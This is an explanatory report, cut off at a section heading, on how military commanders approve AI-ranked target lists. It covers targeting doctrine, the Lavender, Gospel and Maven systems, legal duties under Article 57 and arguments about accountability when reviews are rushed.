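# Human approval of AI-ranked target lists: speed, law and responsibility

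## How an AI-ranked target list reaches a human approver

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and how. Traditionally, analysts read reports and photographs, proposed targets and passed them up to a commander. Several militaries now give part of the early work to AI decision-support systems, which find, classify, rank or propose targets. This is partial automation, because software produces much of the list but a person must still approve each entry before anyone can attack it.

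Such software differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once switched on, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, say the difference lies in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody unless a person accepts the output and acts on it. AI-ranked target lists therefore keep a human "in the loop". As Bode (2025) explains in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, this means a human must authorise each use of force, while a human "on the loop" only supervises and may have a short time in which to veto.

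The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear in practice than on paper. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves whatever appears has in effect turned decision support into an autonomous weapon.

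### From objective to strike

The steps of targeting vary slightly between militaries. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, gives a detailed public account of them. It separates deliberate targeting, which works from prepared lists, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations and usually has to be finished within the same 24 hours.

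Deliberate targeting starts with a commander's objectives. The commander sets priorities and limits, and decides who may validate targets and who may approve the final list. Analysts then break an enemy system, for example air defence, into parts such as radar sites, airfields and fuel stores. They assess how much each part contributes and how quickly the enemy could replace it. For each possible target, they open an electronic folder of imagery, intelligence and legal notes. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target goes on a list of candidates.

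Intelligence agencies may then vet a candidate, an optional step that tests whether it is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that vetting every candidate would overstretch the agencies, and they reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterise or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. A board then validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when force is allowed). A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places.

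Commands nominate validated targets for a set period. American doctrine uses "nomination" both for this step and for the first proposal of a target; this report uses it for any proposed target that still awaits approval. Staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list and draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. They match weapons to targets and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", so the estimate alone cannot settle the matter. If the expected harm passes a fixed limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

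The commander approves the list, crews plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage and feed their findings into the next round. Staff often work on several of these phases at once.

Set against these steps, the uses of AI that Blanchard and Bruun survey fall mostly in the middle.

| Step | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Little so far, though AI war games may have an indirect influence | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits |
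| Finding and classifying | Sift intelligence and flag people or objects that match a pattern | Analysts check the identification and build the folder |
| Nomination | Propose targets and put them in order | Staff and boards validate and prioritise |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Could improve damage estimates by mapping infrastructure; one company has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions | Certified staff make the estimate and a lawyer advises |
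| Approval | No formal part, though earlier outputs shape what the commander sees | The commander or a delegate decides |
| Strike | Track a chosen target and suggest available weapons | Crews attack, suspend or cancel |
| Assessment | Help to judge the damage | Analysts report the result |

In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already urging commanders to automate steps of this process where they could, while warning them not to rely on automation for targeting expertise. The automation they described was largely shared databases, electronic folders and programs that calculate the effects of weapons. Software that proposes targets differs because it takes over part of the search through which analysts used to become familiar with the evidence.

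### From data to a ranked list

Engineers typically start by giving a system that proposes targets data on known targets, and it learns which features tend to go with them. These might be a person's movements, contacts or changes of telephone, or the traffic around a building or the signals coming from it. The system then scores each new case by comparing it with this pattern. Someone chooses a threshold, and every case that scores above it goes on a ranked list.

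The threshold for flagging people strongly affects what share of the list are fighters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system scores 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are fighters. At a high threshold, it flags 1,800 of the fighters and 1 per cent of the 98,000 civilians, or 980 people. The list then holds 2,780 names, about 65 per cent of them fighters. Nominations then run short, and someone lowers the threshold. The system catches another 100 fighters, but it now flags 3 per cent of the civilians, or 2,940 people. The list grows to 4,840 names, fewer than 40 per cent of them fighters. An approver who hears that the system correctly passes over 97 per cent of civilians could easily fail to guess that most of the people on the list are civilians. This happens because civilians greatly outnumber fighters in the population being scored.

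An approver can also misread the score. A score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 per cent chance that the identification is correct only if tests on known cases have shown that about 80 per cent of identifications with that score are correct. The list may also be ranked by something other than confidence, such as military value. A suspected senior commander identified on weak evidence would then rank above an ordinary fighter identified on strong evidence.

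Some errors come from the training data. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, describes one in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian as a threat because the people in its training data moved differently. If the output fits what the human reviewer expects, the reviewer will probably miss the mistake.

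The approver sees a summary of all this. Commanders also worked from summaries before AI. American staff, for example, condense each target folder into a short brief. A screen might show a name or a building, a location, an image, a score and a damage estimate. It might leave out the intercepted messages behind the score, the age of the data, the error rate at the chosen threshold and the cases that fell just below it. Militaries publish little about these displays, so outsiders can rarely tell which of these details a given approver could call up. Bode adds that the outputs lack the context people normally need to make sense of one another's behaviour. An approver can reject a nomination on the list but will find it hard to question choices that someone made about the whole list.

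### Lavender, the Gospel and Maven

Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people, is one of the few that come up repeatedly in public discussion of AI targeting. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that it scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military has described it as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it was a list of people cleared for attack.

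The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is another Israeli system, and it mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it reportedly combines intelligence from several sources to make its recommendations, and humans keep the formal power to authorise a strike. They add that the process around it reportedly puts few obstacles between a recommendation and an attack.

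The American Maven Smart System maps detections from many kinds of sensor, and a user can select a detected object and pass it on as a nomination. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recount that Maven started as a tool for analysing video and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. This history worries them because a legal review of a system for one use does not cover another.

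### Who signs for what

A target nomination usually needs the agreement of several people, each of whom vouches for something different, though the phrase "a human approves each strike" suggests one person making one decision. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States notes that its own doctrine requires intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser to review targets.

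An analyst vouches for a fact, such as that a building is a command post or that a man is the one in the file. Staff who estimate collateral damage vouch for a calculation that follows a set method. The legal adviser advises the commander on whether the strike, as the others have described it, would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, but only the commander can order it. The commander uses the facts and the estimate to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, then orders or refuses the attack.

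Each of these approvals relies on the ones before it. A lawyer who reviews a strike on a command post will generally accept the analyst's judgment that it is one, so a wrong classification at the start, where AI is used, can pass through several competent reviews. Under American doctrine, consultation does not spread responsibility. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting by the agencies is not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". Assaad and Dorsey likewise argue that commanders remain responsible for verifying and validating targets, whatever system produced them.

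### The law an approver has to apply

International humanitarian law, which American officials usually call the law of war, governs the conduct of armed conflict. Its most basic rule for targeting, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A normally civilian building becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The last condition matters for any list prepared in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that if enemy troops occupy a school and then leave, attackers may no longer have the right to attack it.

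Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. The rule gives no formula for weighing one against the other, so even with an estimate of casualties, someone must judge whether they would be excessive.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the main text on the precautions attackers must take before and during a strike. Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Greipl observes that these words imply a human decision-maker. Those people must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacks that would break the rule of proportionality.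 A further clause requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. States commonly understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. Lawyers disagree about how much checking this requires when nominations arrive quickly.

As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel never signed. Customary law fills most of this gap because it can impose the same duties on states that have not joined a treaty. It develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the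 Red Cross (ICRC) lists customary rules that match each part of Article 57, and it holds that its customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

Treaty and customary law differ on some points, including how to treat doubt about whether a target is civilian. In its reservations to the NATO doctrine, the United States denied that customary law contains any presumption that a person or object is civilian. In 2023, however, the Defense Department revised its Law of War Manual to have commanders presume civilian status unless the information available indicates otherwise. The issue affects what an approver should do when an AI system's score indicates that a nomination is only probably right.

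### Four ways of answering for a strike

Blanchard and Bruun report that states agree humans are responsible for these legal judgements and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. This agreement doesn't settle which humans are responsible or what being accountable for a strike involves, and people use "accountable" to mean at least four different things.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and another state that brings a claim need not prove that any particular soldier was guilty. The usual remedy is reparation.

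Individual criminal liability depends on the person's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers those who intentionally direct attacks at civilians and those who launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It is much less settled whether recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, is enough for liability. That uncertainty bears on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

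The armed service handles professional discipline, and a lawyer may also face discipline from the bar. Carelessness can be enough to justify discipline. Penalties range from a written reprimand to loss of command or a court-martial for dereliction of duty.

A person can be morally to blame without a tribunal's ruling. To decide whether someone is, philosophers generally ask whether they knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen, and whether they had enough control to act otherwise.

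The four may not all apply to the same strike. If an officer approves a nomination based on an old photograph and the strike kills a family, the state may owe reparation even though nobody committed a crime. The service may reprimand the officer even though a fair observer thinks no one in that position could have known. Or the officer may be plainly to blame, but nobody is in practice made to answer for the deaths, which is an accountability gap. A responsibility gap occurs when there is serious harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

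Whether partial automation changes any of this depends first on whether software that finds and ranks targets produces nominations faster, and whether that shortens review time, the time an approver spends on each nomination. It did for the Israeli officers who told +972 Magazine that their reviews lasted about 20 seconds. If review time does shrink, it is harder to say who is responsible. An approver who has less time and sees less of the evidence may still be responsible for everything a slower approver would have been, or some of that responsibility may pass to the people who built the list and set its pace, or to nobody.

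## The view that a signature carries full responsibility at any speed

Many military lawyers and government officials think that an approver is fully responsible for a strike, however fast the nomination arrived and however much of it software prepared. They see no need for new law, because the existing duties apply to people whatever tools they use. An approver who signs after 20 seconds, on paper or with a click, has the same duties as one who signs after two days, but has probably failed to carry them out.

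### The argument from the text of the law

Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty to verify a target stays with the people who use the software's output to plan or decide on an attack. Leah West, a Canadian law professor and former army officer, defends this position at length in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024). She wrote the paper to support Canada's work with other states on accountability for military AI. Much of it concerns autonomous weapons, but she applies the argument to decision-support systems too.

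On this view, a ranked list is one more source of intelligence, alongside satellite images, intercepted calls and informants. Commanders have always acted on sources they could not fully check. An informant may lie to get revenge, so a careful officer finds out how often the informant has been right before and looks for other evidence to confirm the latest tip, and proponents of this view say officers should treat software the same way.

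West lists what a commander needs to know before relying on an AI system to choose targets. The list includes how many people and objects of doubtful status are in the area, and how well the system tells fighters from civilians. It also includes how often someone updates the data, how the system weighs old information against new, and whether its designers set it to leave doubtful cases alone. The last item is whether operators can make the system pass over targets that are lawful but off limits under the rules of engagement. An approver looking at one nomination on a screen could answer few of these questions. Somebody has to answer most of them before the first nomination appears, which is why West strongly emphasizes training and predictable systems.

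She also proposes comparing the software with the available analysts. If it identifies targets or estimates civilian harm less well than they would, the law forbids relying on it, and a commander who does so has broken the law even if no civilian dies. If it does better, the duty to take precautions may oblige the commander to use it. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war whom West cites, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2012, writing that a commander could lawfully use one only where no other available system would achieve the same objective with less collateral damage.

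West's rule is stricter than a promise to keep a human in the loop, since a commander could break it by adopting a poor system even if every approver were careful. It is also hard to apply, because someone would have to test the software and the analysts on the same cases, under something like wartime conditions. Few commanders will have such a test available.

West thinks the fear of an accountability gap is overblown. She says critics wrongly assume that somebody in the chain of command could be criminally liable whenever civilians die in war, when lawful attacks and honest mistakes can also kill civilians. She argues that AI does not make it harder than before to hold commanders and states liable. Where no individual is at fault, the state may still be responsible.

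Her answer depends on investigators being able to find out why people approved a strike. In a survey of expert reactions to Israel's use of AI, written for the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024), Klaudia Klonowska reports a concern that systems whose outputs nobody can explain would hamper investigations into possible violations.

### What a reasonable commander would have done

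An approver can take proper care and still be wrong about a target. Military lawyers therefore judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time.

They usually trace this standard, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In late 1944 his army retreated through Finnmark, in northern Norway, and he believed that Soviet forces were close behind. He ordered his troops to remove the population and destroy the houses to deny the pursuers shelter. The pursuit he feared never came, and the destruction was unnecessary. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, though it convicted him of other crimes. The judges asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions as they appeared to him at the time.

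The case concerned property. Honesty alone would be a lenient test for an attack that kills people, because an honest commander can still be careless. Later practice added an objective element. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote that the standard for weighing civilian harm against military advantage should be that of a "reasonable military commander". Three years later the tribunal's judges convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making "reasonable use of the information available".

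An approver's responsibility for an AI-ranked target depends heavily on which information counts as "available". Suppose software flags a house as a weapons store, and the electronic folder contains a two-week-old report that a family has moved in. The approver reads only the summary on the screen and signs, and the strike kills the family. The Rendulic rule protects the approver from being judged on facts that emerged after the strike, but the report was already in the folder. A reasonable commander would have opened it or asked someone who had. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders decide on information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", which covers more than the summary on the screen.

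The standard can also clear an approver. If the folder contained nothing about the family, several sources supported the classification and tests had shown the software to be reliable, the approver may have made a reasonable mistake. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described this test when discussing the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He told Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Corn is also concerned about speed, and compared the current American approach to sprinting with scissors.

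### The duty to refuse

Article 57's duties to verify targets and to refrain from disproportionate attacks imply a duty to refuse hurried approvals, although the article has no separate rule about them. An approver who has checked nothing has no basis for saying that a strike meets either duty. The lawful choices are to take more time, pass the nomination to someone who has time, or reject it.

On this view, haste is no excuse. A driver who hits a pedestrian at twice the speed limit can't plead that the car was going too fast to stop in time. Likewise, an approver who signed too quickly to notice a mistake was already at fault for signing.

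The word "feasible" allows for some haste. When a rocket crew is preparing to fire, the enemy causes the hurry, and a short check may be all that anyone can manage. A warehouse that will still be there tomorrow allows more time. If the approver hurried over it only because headquarters wanted a hundred targets by evening, a longer check was feasible and the approver should have insisted on it.

### The Israeli military's account of its reviews

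The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has defended its use of Lavender and the Gospel on similar grounds. In an account of its procedures published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, it calls media reports that the two systems select targets by themselves "completely false" (IDF, 2024).

According to this account, an analyst who receives a suggestion from the Gospel must examine its basis independently and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve that finding. Analysts may not treat a person as a target merely because he appears in Lavender.

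After hearing from legal and other advisers, an operational commander, not an intelligence officer, decides whether to strike. Before each strike, staff must take precautions and assess proportionality, and they may not approve a whole category of strikes at once.

If reviewers followed these rules, each nomination would pass through several separate human judgments, and a software mistake would have to get past all of them. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also say that the systems are used only at a very preliminary stage. Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the systems' proposals, but he has conceded that people under pressure are more likely to accept a recommendation.

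The IDF's account describes what reviewers are supposed to do, and the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both descriptions may be accurate. *Expedient or Reckless*, by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, suggests that the military describes the design of the tools while the officers describe their use. Elliott also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Klonowska found that, as of June 2024, the IDF had not said how long reviews took. The procedure may also count against the officers who signed, because it requires an analyst to explore each suggestion thoroughly. Someone who spent 20 seconds on one would have broken the military's own rules and probably the law.

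Elliott doubts that the lawyers could have kept up either. From the IDF's announcements he calculates that it struck about 36 targets an hour over the first 100 hours, and he guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time. These figures are less damning than he suggests, because if each target went to one lawyer, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That's short for a difficult case but could be enough for a rocket site that others had already examined.

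Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied under Elliott's article that the law does not require a lawyer to read every file. Cox has reviewed thousands of these files and considers a full legal review good practice when there is time. Cox also objected to relying on unnamed sources, which is a fair criticism, but the IDF could answer those sources by publishing its review times.

### Whether faster software leaves more time to check

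Supporters of this view also argue that AI can make approvals more careful. The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Software can find an old report that a tired analyst would miss, or flag that two sources disagree about who lives in a building. If it handles the searching, analysts can spend their time on the hard cases.

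Whether faster software gives analysts more time to check each target depends on how many target nominations the commander asks for. Suppose ten analysts work eight hours a day each, and a nomination takes six hours to find and two to check. They can send forward ten a day. Software then cuts the time to find each one to half an hour. If the commander still wants ten a day, the analysts can spend seven and a half hours checking each nomination, nearly four times as long as before. If the commander wants eighty, they have half an hour to check each one, a quarter of the original time.

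Retired general Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East until 2025, described a system there that could attack more than a thousand targets a day. Lyngaas notes that as the data grew, the military needed more people to review and approve potential targets. If a commander adds software and increases the number of nominations without adding reviewers, the extra nominations use up the time the software saved.

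### What American policy requires

American officials have said repeatedly that humans remain responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he also praised AI tools for cutting hours or days of work to seconds.

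David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, called the school bombing in Minab "a human judgement" that AI had helped with, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. He qualified this with "I believe", and he had no part in the operation. Neither man said how long the approvers took or what they looked at. Their statements would apply equally to a commander who read the whole folder and one who glanced at a summary, but under Article 57 only the first may have done enough.

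The main written policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

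The United States deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, American officials pointed out that an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still use it badly. They added that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers weapons from missile defence to drones, but it leaves an approver who thinks reviews have become too fast with no minimum time or list of required checks to cite.

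It is unclear how far the directive applies to decision support. It governs weapon systems, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as alerting operators to targets and ranking them. But a program at headquarters that ranks nominations does not fire anything, and its output may go to many different weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, and says that this would require a new definition. Still, when Lyngaas asked about the legal guidance on AI in war, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said that responsibility for any AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

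CSIS reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

General guidance on AI covers decision support more clearly but is less binding. In 2021 the Pentagon issued six principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. In a January 2026 memo, it announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", which adds pressure to adopt AI quickly. The officials who defended the use of AI in the Iran war later that year still placed responsibility for each strike on people.

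The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked officials on ten military AI projects how they applied the 2021 principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The GAO looked at only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so its figures are not a measure of how common these problems are. The findings still matter for West's argument because a commander can reasonably rely on software only if somebody has tested it and keeps checking that it works. The office that helps teach the principles had also filled only three of its ten posts by February.

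### Whether a junior officer can refuse

The duty to refuse looks least realistic at the bottom of the chain of command. A lieutenant with 60 nominations to clear in an eight-hour shift would have eight minutes for each. The lieutenant could easily turn down one, but turning down 40 because there was no time to check them would hold up the operation, and a superior might find a faster lieutenant. Nor could the lieutenant point to a mistake in any of the 40, having had no time to look for one. Klonowska has argued that a fast, heavy flow of recommendations creates a climate in which people feel they should not ignore them.

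The law on orders gives the lieutenant little help. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but an order to clear 60 nominations by morning isn't manifestly unlawful.

Defenders of the view can reply that the lieutenant can, without disobeying anyone, mark the nomination as unverified and pass it up, so that the commander has to decide knowing that nobody has checked it. Pressure from above might be a reason for a lighter punishment, but the target is still unchecked. Cox's experience suggests that people in the process can stop bad strikes. Cox often raised concerns that others had missed and believes that this prevented civilian deaths on several occasions. But Cox was an experienced lawyer reviewing files late in the war in Afghanistan, at a pace that Cox says was far slower than in Gaza.

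Another possible reply is to move human judgment to a point where people have full information and no time pressure, as a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends. For a fixed target such as an airfield, planners could do most of the checking weeks ahead. Someone would still have to confirm before the strike that nothing had changed, because a building that was a barracks when planners checked it may since have become a school.

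The commander's own duties offer a better answer to the objection. West draws on the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who argues that commanders must train and organise their units in a way that serves the law of war. A commander who sets a pace too fast for anyone to check targets has failed in that duty, whatever the junior officers sign. The commander can slow the flow of targets, bring in more reviewers or have the engineers raise the threshold for flagging a target, while the lieutenant can only withhold a signature. On this view, a lieutenant who signs without checking is still at fault, but the commander who left no time for checking is more at fault.

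## The view that approval without time to judge fails the law's own test

A lieutenant who approves 60 target nominations in a shift may not have made a decision about each one. Some lawyers and philosophers regard this as the main defect of hurried approval. They argue that the law requires a person to judge each attack, and that approval given too quickly to involve any judgement does not meet this requirement.

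In *The ‘Need’ for Speed*, the international lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey base this argument mainly on officers' statements about Gaza. They write that the speed and volume of nominations, and the complexity of the data behind them, "may make human judgment impossible or, de facto, meaningless".

West would also condemn a 20-second approval, but she would treat it as a breach of a rule that a more careful officer could have followed. Bo and Dorsey doubt that anyone could follow the rule at the pace the Israeli officers described. If they are right, more careful officers would not solve the problem, and an armed force can't use a human signature to show that it obeyed the law.

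People at the ICRC have made a similar argument. Wen Zhou, an ICRC legal adviser, and Greipl accept that software can inform a decision about whether someone is a lawful target, but say it should never replace human judgement. Two other ICRC advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, recommend "tactical patience", which means waiting, where the situation allows, to understand more and find more options.

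However, Article 57 never mentions deliberation. A soldier who instantly returns a sniper's fire may fully comply with it. Much of Bo and Dorsey's argument therefore depends on how much checking was feasible.

### Haste that the attacker chose

Several states interpret "feasible" in line with the definition in two 1980 protocols to a UN weapons convention, which includes both humanitarian and military considerations. A patrol under fire from a house has only seconds to act and may be able to confirm only where the shots are coming from, whereas people planning a strike a month ahead can send a drone and compare photographs.

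Feasibility is harder to judge when the attacker could have taken longer but had a military reason for speed. A commander might argue that hitting a thousand targets on the first day stops the enemy from dispersing its missiles, saving lives on the commander's own side. Military planners call this getting inside the opponent's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Because the definition of feasible includes military considerations, the commander could say that longer checks were not feasible.

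The first paragraph of Article 57 weakens this plea. It requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, a term that covers more than individual attacks. A commander who sets the tempo of a campaign and the number of reviewers is already conducting operations, so the duty applies before reviewers see the first nominated target. The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about targets. A system that can propose a thousand targets a day but check only a hundred would hardly meet that requirement.

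The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol also warns that attackers might neglect their duties to civilians if the success of operations in general counted towards what is feasible. There is a looser analogy in the law of state responsibility, where a state can't plead necessity for breaking an obligation if it helped to create the emergency. The analogy is loose because that rule concerns excuses for a breach, while "feasible" helps to determine whether there was a breach at all.

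No international court appears to have ruled on haste that an attacker imposed on itself. The most defensible reading of the law is probably that a commander may plead lack of time only for a particular target, by showing what would have been lost by waiting another half-hour. Waiting might have meant losing the chance to stop a mobile launcher that was preparing to fire, but it would usually have made no difference for a barracks that had been on the list for weeks. Even if surprise requires bombing both in the same minute, the attacker can check the barracks earlier.

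On this reading, the haste described in the testimony Bo and Dorsey quote would be hard to excuse. One Israeli source told +972 Magazine that there was no time to look closely at targets and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another said that forces sometimes saved time by shelling a wide area around a phone's approximate location, when a little more work would have narrowed down the location. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts can't establish how common this was. But if the accounts are accurate, the attacker's own demand for targets and its habits created much of the hurry.

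A known error rate makes skipping the check even harder to justify. Bo and Dorsey cite reports that the Israeli systems were right about 90 per cent of the time. An approver who knows that about one nomination in ten is wrong has reason to doubt each one. According to the ICRC's commentary, which is influential but not binding, even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information.

### Why proportionality is harder to speed up

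Software can speed up target identification without necessarily making it worse. Whether a building stores rockets is a question of fact, so engineers can test a system on buildings whose use they already know. They have no comparable set of right answers for proportionality, because somebody must weigh deaths, injuries and damage against a different kind of thing, military advantage. The ICRC's commentary describes this weighing as a matter of common sense and good faith.

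Two proposed strikes might each carry an estimate of five civilian deaths. One would kill an officer who is about to direct an assault, and the other an officer whose deputy already does most of the job. The second strike gains much less, but an approver will discover this only by asking about the deputy. Faster software can produce the estimate sooner without reducing the time an approver needs to ask that question and think about the answer.

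In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) warns that numbers can replace this weighing. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a ceiling on expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. American forces used such ceilings in the campaign against Islamic State, and the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. In their defence, the ceilings determined who had to approve a strike and were never meant to define how many deaths were lawful.

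Dorsey is concerned that a commander who sees an estimate of 12 deaths under a ceiling of 20 may feel that the matter is settled. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's later judgements to stay close to the first number they see. Officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter, and one said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". The IDF's published procedure, by contrast, requires a separate assessment before each strike.

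The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, whose work Dorsey draws on, studies how decision-support systems present choices. A screen might offer three ways of attacking a house, with estimates of 12, seven and five civilian deaths, and highlight the last. The approver compares the three, and five deaths seems humane by comparison. The screen doesn't show a fourth option, which is to wait until the children have left for school and accept some risk of losing the target. An approver with 20 seconds will almost certainly choose from the screen, but given half an hour might ask what else was possible.

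Staff officers have always steered commanders too, by deciding which options to present in paper briefings. But a commander can ask a staff officer what they left out, and an experienced commander will. Engineers could reduce the problem by putting "wait" and "do not strike" on every screen, although an approver would still need time to consider them.

### Two tests for human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch has worked on the consequences of losing such control for more than a decade, according to its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares recent US Senate bills on military AI and finds that none fully defines the phrase.

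Diplomats have not agreed on a definition either. At UN talks that ended in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Those talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty might not cover ranked target lists. Rosen and Anderson-Samways find the same gap in Directive 3000.09 in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

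In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact account with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole decision-making system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. They wrote about autonomous systems, but their conditions also apply to a person approving targets from a ranked list.

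In the earlier example, the folder on a house contains a report that a family has moved in. If the process tracks that fact, the report will affect whether the strike goes ahead. An approver with 20 seconds signs whether or not the report is there. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said they used the time mainly to check that the target was a man, so their review could respond to that fact and little else. An approver with 30 minutes can open the folder, find the report and ask for another look at the house. But if the software shows only a summary, the approver won't learn about the family even with the extra time.

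A 20-second approval can also end a process that tracks the facts well. If an analyst spent two hours on the file the day before and would have taken the house off the list if they had found the family, the final approval matters much less. One person's review time therefore can't show whether the whole process was under human control. Investigators would have to know what every earlier reviewer did.

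Whether a strike can be traced to a responsible person depends more on training than on time. The approver with 20 seconds probably knows that others will blame them for a mistake, but may not know the system's error rate or the kinds of people it tends to misclassify. An approver with 30 minutes and no training may not know these things either. The strike could instead be traced to a commander who understood all of this and chose the pace anyway, even if the approver contributed almost nothing to the decision.

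### How routine approval wears down restraint

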